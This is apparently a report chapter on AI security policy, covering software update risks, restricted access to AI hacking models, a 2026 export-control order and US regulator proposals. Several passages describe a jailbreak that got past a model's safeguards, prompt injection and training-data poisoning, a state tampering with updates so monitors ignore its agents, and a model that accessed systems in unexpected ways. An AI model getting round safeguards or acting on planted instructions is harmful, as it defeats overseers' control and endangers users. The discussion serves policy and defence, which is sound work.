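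SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login details, and compares the results. This addresses the cause of the breach much better than another signature would. It would not stop a dishonest employee who changed the source code before the build, so someone also has to review the code.

The government's reforms have been less durable. President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, partly in response to the attack, and the White House later required many software suppliers to declare on a standard form that they followed secure practices. The Trump administration withdrew that requirement in January 2026. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a single approach for all agencies. Vought argued in *Adopting a Risk-based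 Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and that each agency should choose checks that suit its own risks.

Vought, the White House budget director, had a reasonable complaint, since a supplier's promise about its own practices is weak evidence. A supplier in SolarWinds's position could have signed the common form in good faith while intruders were in its build system. But dropping the form does not give agencies better evidence, and a small agency may lack the staff to design its own checks.

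### Slow releases and urgent repairs

Suppose that the AI agency's software runs on 10 million systems. If the agency first sends each update to 1% of them and catches any fault there, the damage is limited to:

10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000 systems

The first systems to receive an update have to resemble the rest. If 200,000 of 10 million systems use an unusual chip and none of them are among the first 100,000 updated, a fault that affects only that chip will go unnoticed until it disables all 200,000.

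Waiting also leaves the other systems with the flaw that the update repairs. Suppose the agency sends an update to 1% of systems on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third, and that an average of one update in 100 has a fault that disables every system it reaches. Sending updates to everyone at once would disable an average of 100,000 systems per update. Sending them in stages would reduce that average to 1,000.

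During the two days of waiting, 99% and then 90% of systems are unrepaired. If attackers break into a share *r* of the unrepaired systems each day, the delay costs:

10,000,000 × *r* × (0.99 + 0.90) = 18,900,000 × *r*

When *r* is above about 0.5%, the loss from releasing the update in stages exceeds the 99,000 saved, so the agency should hurry. Otherwise, it should release the update in stages. This threshold counts a disabled system and a hacked one as equally bad. A stolen AI model is usually worse than a day without service, because nobody can take it back, so the agency should hurry at a lower *r* when the flaw exposes model weights.

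A security update installed after a break-in may not remove the intruder. In early 2021, hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. GAO notes that they could keep control of a server after its owner had fixed the flaws.

Staged releases would protect frontier developers less well than ordinary computer users, because there are so few developers. An agency that licensed ten companies could not try an update on 1% of them, so it would have to start with a small share of the machines at each company, or with one company that agreed to go first. Each developer's systems are also unusual, so an update that worked at one company could still fail at another.

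### One supplier or several

A single supplier is a single point of failure, and the obvious remedy is to have more than one. Suppose that *k* suppliers divide the 10 million systems equally, and that each has a chance *p* of a disastrous fault in a year. The expected number of systems hit is:

*k* × (10,000,000 ÷ *k*) × *p* = 10,000,000 × *p*

Adding suppliers does not change the average, because the *k* cancels out. However, if the suppliers' faults are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same year falls from *p* to *pᵏ*. The table uses a *p* of 1%, so the average is 100,000 systems a year in every row.

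| Suppliers | Systems hit when one fails | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 5 million | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 4 | 2.5 million | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

With several suppliers, failures are more frequent but smaller. This is preferable when damage grows faster than the number of systems that fail. If all of a city's hospitals lose their computers at once, urgent patients have nowhere to go, but if only half do, the other half can take those patients.

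Giving each developer a different security supplier raises the risk when one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose four frontier developers hold equally dangerous models, each protected by a different supplier's access controls. A thief who wants any one of the models needs only one supplier's controls to fail, which is almost four times as likely as with a single supplier. A developer would be better protected against theft by using two suppliers' controls together, so that a thief has to defeat both. Using different suppliers for different companies makes more sense for software whose main danger is that it might stop working.

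The last column of the table is also much too optimistic, because suppliers are rarely independent. They use the same free software libraries and hire from the same companies, and two of the approved payment card scanning vendors in an earlier section shared one scanner. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flaw in something all the suppliers use, adding more suppliers cannot reduce the yearly chance of a total failure below 1 in 1,000.

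The CrowdStrike failure gives some support to the case for software diversity. Mac and Linux machines kept running, and so did the great majority of Windows machines. But the number of machines affected is a limited measure of the damage, because a supplier with a small share of the market can still disrupt a whole economy if its customers include enough airlines and banks.

The main argument for a single supplier is that it may get more systems patched. One agency can write one patch and set one deadline. With several suppliers, some will be slow, and each may assume that another is responsible for fixing a flaw. The change of the domain-name root key is a mild example of uneven distribution, since IANA warns that software makers differ in how and when they distribute the new key.

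Suppose that a single supplier repairs 95% of the 10 million systems within a week, while four suppliers manage an average of 85%. Attackers then break into a tenth of the systems that still have the flaw:

| | Unrepaired after a week | Broken into |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Four suppliers | 1,500,000 | 150,000 |

With four suppliers, each serious flaw would lead to the loss of 100,000 more systems. On these invented figures, having several suppliers would be worse on average, and the case for it would depend on how much people want to avoid losing all 10 million systems at once.

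An agency could get much of both benefits by coordinating repairs without writing all of them. It could warn every approved supplier of a flaw at once, set a deadline, test the repairs and remove suppliers that were repeatedly late. Microsoft's programme already works somewhat like this for Windows security software.

### A compulsory channel into another country's AI

A government that controlled the agency's updates could use them to copy the model weights of a rival's AI or watch what people used it for. It could also weaken the AI's misuse filters for its own hackers, or make the monitors ignore its own agents. In a crisis, it could shut the rival's AI down.

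A state could covertly gain access to the agency's update system by bribing or threatening staff, stealing keys, or using its own laws to give secret orders to the agency if it had offices on the state's territory. The SolarWinds attack shows that this kind of access is valuable enough for a state to spend well over a year getting it. GAO judged that the Russians, who mainly wanted to spy, could have carried out "far more destructive operations".

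SolarWinds's customers could at least disconnect the product once they knew about the attack, but a licensed AI developer would be breaking the law if it removed the agency's software. A compulsory channel would also take away the control that customers gained from the reforms after the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike now lets them delay its rules, and Microsoft leaves its automatic recovery program off in the business editions of Windows until an administrator turns it on.

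Dividing the signing keys among countries would help, but the number of officers required to sign matters a lot. If a signature needed three of seven national officers, any three allied countries could send software to everyone else, and blocking an update would take five refusals. If it needed five, any three countries could block an update, including an urgent repair to a flaw their own spies were using.

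The agency could also publish every update in a permanent public record and have machines reject anything missing from it. That would stop a government from secretly sending a special version to one country, but not from sending every country a version that behaves differently depending on where it is running. Experts in each country would therefore need to read the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that their file matches the published one. Access to the source code would help rival governments find hidden functions, but also accidental bugs that they could exploit.

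The most effective safeguard would be to require a second signature from the receiving country, whose regulator could examine each update and refuse it. This would protect the country from the agency, but it would also let a lax or hostile government leave flaws open in its own companies' systems, and examining each update might delay urgent repairs by days.

The United States and China would probably insist on writing and installing their own security software. In that case, the agency could send warnings and suggested repairs, and make a developer's licence depend on proof that it had fixed each flaw by the deadline. The agency would have no direct access to any developer's AI and would have to rely on auditors to find out whether developers had made the repairs.

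## Who may use AI security tools

In 2026 AI models became better at finding software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The models could help people repair those flaws, but they could also help criminals and spies break into computers, so Anthropic and OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to users they had vetted. In June a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models for every customer. In December the two companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the details from the public. An international agency might have shared the tools more fairly, but few governments would have trusted it with the cryptographic findings. Any restriction would also have worked only until other developers caught up.

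### Anthropic's chosen defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

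Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including 6,202 in over 1,000 open-source projects.

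Repairs were much slower. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed only 97. A volunteer who receives a dozen reports has to check each one, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Large companies have security staff for this, so they probably benefited much more from early access.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, this time including some in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A public body might well have used similar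 criteria, but the announcement describes no way for rejected organisations to appeal.

Access has since become more routine. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and life scientists have a separate programme. Under the current terms, set out in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. The public can use the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky requests.

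OpenAI took a similar approach. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first users of Mythos. Anthropic agreed to give it access after weeks of difficult negotiations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months later, Techzine reported, and by then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, that ENISA could not use.

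The talks dealt partly with how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic needs to monitor how customers use the model to catch misuse, but when a government agency scans its own network with Mythos, that monitoring could show a foreign company where the network is weak.

IAPP reported that while the EU was still pressing Anthropic, OpenAI offered the European Commission its own new model and began contacting member states. This gave European governments an alternative, but they still depended on an American company's decision.

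### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

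The government based the order on export controls and cited its national security powers. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The government could therefore restrict an online service without a law on AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

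The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic replied that this had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company, the US and UK governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard industry-wide would stop nearly all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

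If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, the order was an overreaction, but almost all the public evidence came from Anthropic. The company also expected someone to find a much broader jailbreak eventually, so officials had some reason to treat a narrow one as a warning. Either way, banning foreigners was a poor remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the June order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, according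 to a letter DW described. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, which gave officials a say before the launch rather than after it. The export-control episode also led to proposals for a permanent American regulator. But one government's letter had cut off Fable's users in other countries, and a better American procedure would still give those countries' governments no say.

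### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic published its first cryptographic discoveries in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The later discoveries did affect systems in use, and the companies handled them very differently. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately, and urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On 30 November, Anthropic had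 published a separate, impractical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, so even experts struggled to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography in use (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods or publish how they had found the weaknesses, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

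The government may have done more than give advice. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The sources also described possible new rules, including requiring security clearances for researchers and letting the NSA see important findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

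Secrecy gives organisations time to replace the weak methods before attackers learn how to break them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work. But the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government. Having NIST speak rather than the NSA would help with trust, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones.

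### What an international agency could have done

An agency in the same position would first have had to check the findings, which a small team of cryptographers could do, and then decide what to tell its members.

Sharing the full method with every government would be reckless. If each government that knew it had a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five governments and 85% with 190. Many governments also have spies who would want to use the method themselves.

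The agency would not need to share the method, however. The NSA could recommend post-quantum cryptography without naming the weak algorithms, and an agency could have given every country the same advice on the same day, which would have been fairer than what happened. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels and could confirm that it was new and valid. Countries without such channels had to trust the American claim.

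UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), citing Politico, reports that European experts already feared becoming dependent on American intelligence. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission nonetheless shared the American concern, and that German officials did not rule out earlier deadlines for the switch.

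A joint confirmation by American, Chinese and European cryptographers would be more convincing than one from the NSA or its closest allies. But each government might expect its own expert to share the method with it. The agency could limit the check to a few people from countries that do little code-breaking, though the great powers might then doubt their competence.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details of flaws that nobody had yet repaired. The agency could also do this to prove later that it had not changed its account of a flaw, but the hash would not convince anyone that the flaw was real until the agency released the details.

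A larger obstacle is that the agency might never hear of the discovery. If the United States classified such research, an American company could break the law by reporting it to an international body. The agency would then know only what the US government chose to share, roughly Britain's position.

### How long a restriction lasts

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a similar warning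 from intelligence agencies.

These are forecasts, and some of the companies making them sell security products. But the gap between the leading companies does seem short. Less than five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level, although OpenAI defines that level itself and it may not match what Mythos Preview could do.

The gap between restricted and general-purpose models is also short. In Anthropic's own test of hacking skill, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Safeguards are therefore the main thing keeping such abilities from the public.

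Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose weights are public, so the most important date is when the first such model matches Mythos Preview at hacking. There is little good evidence on how long that will take. Anthropic's forecast covers rival companies in general, so open-weight developers may take longer than 12 months, or one of the first rivals to catch up may publish its weights.

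Even a year might not be enough for repairs. Maintainers fixed 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws in roughly the first two months of Project Glasswing, or about 50 a month. At that pace, they would fix about 600 more in another year and leave about 900 open. The true pace may be much faster, since many maintainers had only just received their reports and AI can help write repairs. But the 1,596 were a fraction of the flaws found, and defenders keep finding more.

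Falling prices will help both attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, so a search that cost $1,000 in tokens in the spring would now cost $320.

### Open release, vetted access or a public body

Open release would let every volunteer maintainer and small country use the tools without asking permission, but it would also equip every criminal. Vetted access lets a developer start quickly, watch for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules. But the developer may favour its large customers, and the system has to grow enormously. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced tools, and nobody could vet that many as carefully as the first 50.

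A public body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and pay for users who cannot afford access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body combining public and private organisations might be ideal for this work in the medium term. But a public body would not automatically be fair. When the US government decided in June who could have Mythos 5, it started with American organisations.

| | Open release | Vetting by the developer | Allocation by a public body |
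|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the tools | Anyone who can run them | Organisations the developer approves | Organisations that meet public criteria |
| Can anyone withdraw access? | No, once the weights are public | Yes | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Who is likely to lose out | Victims of new attackers | Small organisations and some governments | Countries with little influence over the body |
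| Main weakness | Misuse | Favouritism | Delay and political bargaining |

The best rule depends on how far other developers have caught up. While only one or two companies have a particular capability, vetted access gives defenders a head start, and a public body could make sure that access reaches the hospitals and volunteers a company might overlook. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, keeping the older one from defenders does more harm than good. An agency should therefore give each restriction an expiry date and renew it only if tests show that public models are still behind.

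Some tools are easier to share than a model like Mythos. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's website that gives its authors' own views, argues that countries need shared methods, common tools and ways to exchange information because AI systems operate across borders. One of its examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. Some of these attacks may work on several models with small changes, so a test that one country develops could help many others. Another example is data poisoning, in which malicious documents in a model's training data plant a hidden weakness. Researchers found in 2025 that as few as 250 such documents could do this, and developers in many countries may train on the same public documents.

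The post proposes shared benchmarks, common places to test models, and better channels for reporting AI flaws, which often do not fit existing procedures. National AI institutes, universities and cybersecurity authorities would do most of the work, with the G7 and the OECD coordinating. A collection of working attacks would be valuable to criminals, so the agency would have to protect part of it. But governments could begin sharing tests without asking the United States or China to hand over its best model.

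## American plans for a national AI regulator

In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a US federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body to test models under US government supervision, and the Trump administration considered a similar plan. Neither body appears to have existed by early December. The country had voluntary promises from six companies, a California law that makes developers disclose how they manage risks, and three strong bills that Congress had not passed. Critics of a central regulator argue that it would protect the largest companies, work too slowly and give the president too much power over AI.

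### Three plans for checking models

Hassabis published the most detailed of the executives' plans in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a certain level would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies, national laboratories and private auditors to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

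Benchmarks would cover small but capable models, which the compute thresholds in ControlAI's plan could miss. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether it was covered, and a small developer might not volunteer its model for testing.

A bigger gap is that the review comes just before release, so it would have missed OpenAI's unreleased research model, the main cause of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

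Amodei had proposed an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration about a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. It could block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the two plans differ mainly in who would hold the authority. Amodei would give it to government officials, and Hassabis would give it to a private body that officials supervise.

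Only news reports describe the administration's plan. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets (cited in Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). In September, Gadinis wrote that the regulator would report to a Treasury official (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The plan may have changed, or one of these accounts may be wrong.

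According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and they want a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous models. Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan. None of the three plans, as described so far, would have the regulator supply developers with security software.

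### How FINRA works

Two of these plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It is the best-known American self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision.

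A brokerage that wants to sell shares to the public generally has to join FINRA, and its brokers have to pass FINRA's exams. The firm must follow FINRA's rules, most of which need the SEC's approval before they take effect. The SEC can also add or delete rules. FINRA inspects the firm's records and monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing. If it finds a violation, it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

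Expulsion from FINRA is a severe punishment because most brokers cannot do business without being members. A developer that left the voluntary consortium in RAND's study could still sell its models.

FINRA's record is mixed. The libertarian Cato Institute says government control over self-regulation has grown steadily. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review the exchanges' rules and punishments and to enforce the law directly.

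FINRA has also missed very large frauds. It and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering the fraud in his investment advice business, which was outside FINRA's authority. FINRA's board later set up a committee, which found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. An AI regulator whose authority began only when a company released a model could similarly miss problems that arose before release.

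Nobody knows how many frauds FINRA's inspections prevented, so these failures alone don't show whether the system works. Congress considered the model good enough to create similar bodies for the electricity grid and horse racing.

### Private bodies with public power

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give private groups. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final say, but courts disagree about how much control the officials must keep.

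FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court concluded, at an early stage of the case, that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. In 2022 an appeals court struck down the law that gave horse racing's self-regulator its authority, because the supervising agency could not change the self-regulator's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks, but racing groups kept suing, and courts then disagreed about whether the self-regulator could enforce its rules.

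An AI body that could block a company's best model would make decisions worth billions of dollars, so the losers would almost certainly sue.

Thomas believes that careful drafting can meet the objection. In his design, the supervising agency would have to approve every rule and could punish developers directly. It could also give the private body a deadline to write a rule on a particular subject, and write one itself if the body's response was inadequate. A developer could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a court.

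The Cato Institute replies that this kind of supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It suggests that Congress set deadlines for appeals and consider whether to let developers release models with temporary safeguards while appeals are pending. Such a release might be acceptable if the company can withdraw the model, but it would be reckless if the weights are public.

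The Cato Institute prefers several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One would test for cybersecurity risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would decide which models need testing and set minimum standards. Only a government agency could make the final decision to punish a developer or keep a model off the market.

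This is a direct argument against giving one organisation every power, and specialists probably would test better than generalists. But some dangers fall outside the remit of any existing agency. For example, it is unclear which agency would supervise tests of whether an AI agent might escape its developer's control. A model could also pass each specialist's test and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. The review of the Boeing 737 MAX similarly examined changes separately and missed their combined effect.

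### Money, staff and secrets

A regulator has to compete with AI companies for staff. Thomas suggests budgeting about $1 million a year for each good AI engineer, which is more than Congress lets ordinary agencies pay. This pay limit is one of the best arguments for a private body.

An industry that pays its own examiners may influence them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The paper, written in part by former officials of the National Security Agency and NIST, argues that industry money should not fund decisions about what counts as safe, though companies could still pay for shared testing tools.

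Thomas would charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. Suppose that the body employs 300 engineers at $1 million each and that these companies sell $200 billion of computing a year. A charge of 0.15% would then cover the engineers' pay:

$200 billion × 0.15% = $300 million

The largest developers would still pay much of the cost, but none could threaten to withhold its contribution. Thomas would also copy FINRA's board, where 12 public governors outnumber 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry members jointly, so no company would have its own seat.

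Even an honest and well-funded national regulator would be a tempting target for spies, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. An international agency with the same access would be at least as tempting, and its staff would come from countries that spy on one another.

### What the United States has adopted

According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary security reviews and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. That same month, the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Companies therefore did not need a licence to release a model, but the government could still stop them from selling it.

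In August officials and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, urged the administration in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting laws.

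On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. It is voluntary, and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced these:

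| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are working on a real problem, since the July break-in was that kind of access.

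The auditors' position is much weaker. Each company has to hire one by the end of December, a month before the minimum internal standards are due, so the auditor may start with nothing definite to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The published terms also do not require anyone to accredit the auditors or repeat a sample of their work. This looks a lot like the old system in Gujarat, where plants hired their own auditors, except that Gujarat could punish the plants.

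In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

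California's SB 53 does not require a licence or let the state block a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The law mainly helps regulators and the public compare what a company promised with what it did. Gadinis reported in September that California had just registered inspectors, but complained that they had no written standard to inspect against.

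### The bills before Congress

Eleven AI bills had left House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three most important proposals in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

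Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a conventional licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess AI developers. According to Fathom, which supports the bill, these organisations would compete with one another and check whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial changes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single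 incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The July version went to House committees with Republican and Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards. A coalition including ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had told Senate leaders in September that it would accept nothing less than binding standards set by the government (ARI, 2026).

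The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, so this is the bill most likely to have covered OpenAI's research model. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Most of the measures would begin 18 months after the president signed the bill, which would be July 2028 if it were signed in January 2027.

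| Plan or law | Who gives permission | Who examines models | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan | The standards body, once tests are compulsory | The body and federal agencies, with private auditors | The standards body |
| Administration's FINRA-style plan | Not yet public | The new self-regulator | Not yet public |
| Amodei's plan | A federal agency | Outside testers | The agency |
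| White House accord | No one | Auditors that the companies hire | No one |
| SB 53 | No one | The companies, with state checks on their claims | No one |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce regulator | Independent organisations | The Commerce regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | No one, but the government licenses the testers | Licensed independent organisations | The government |
| SAFE AI Act | No separate licence, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |

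A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

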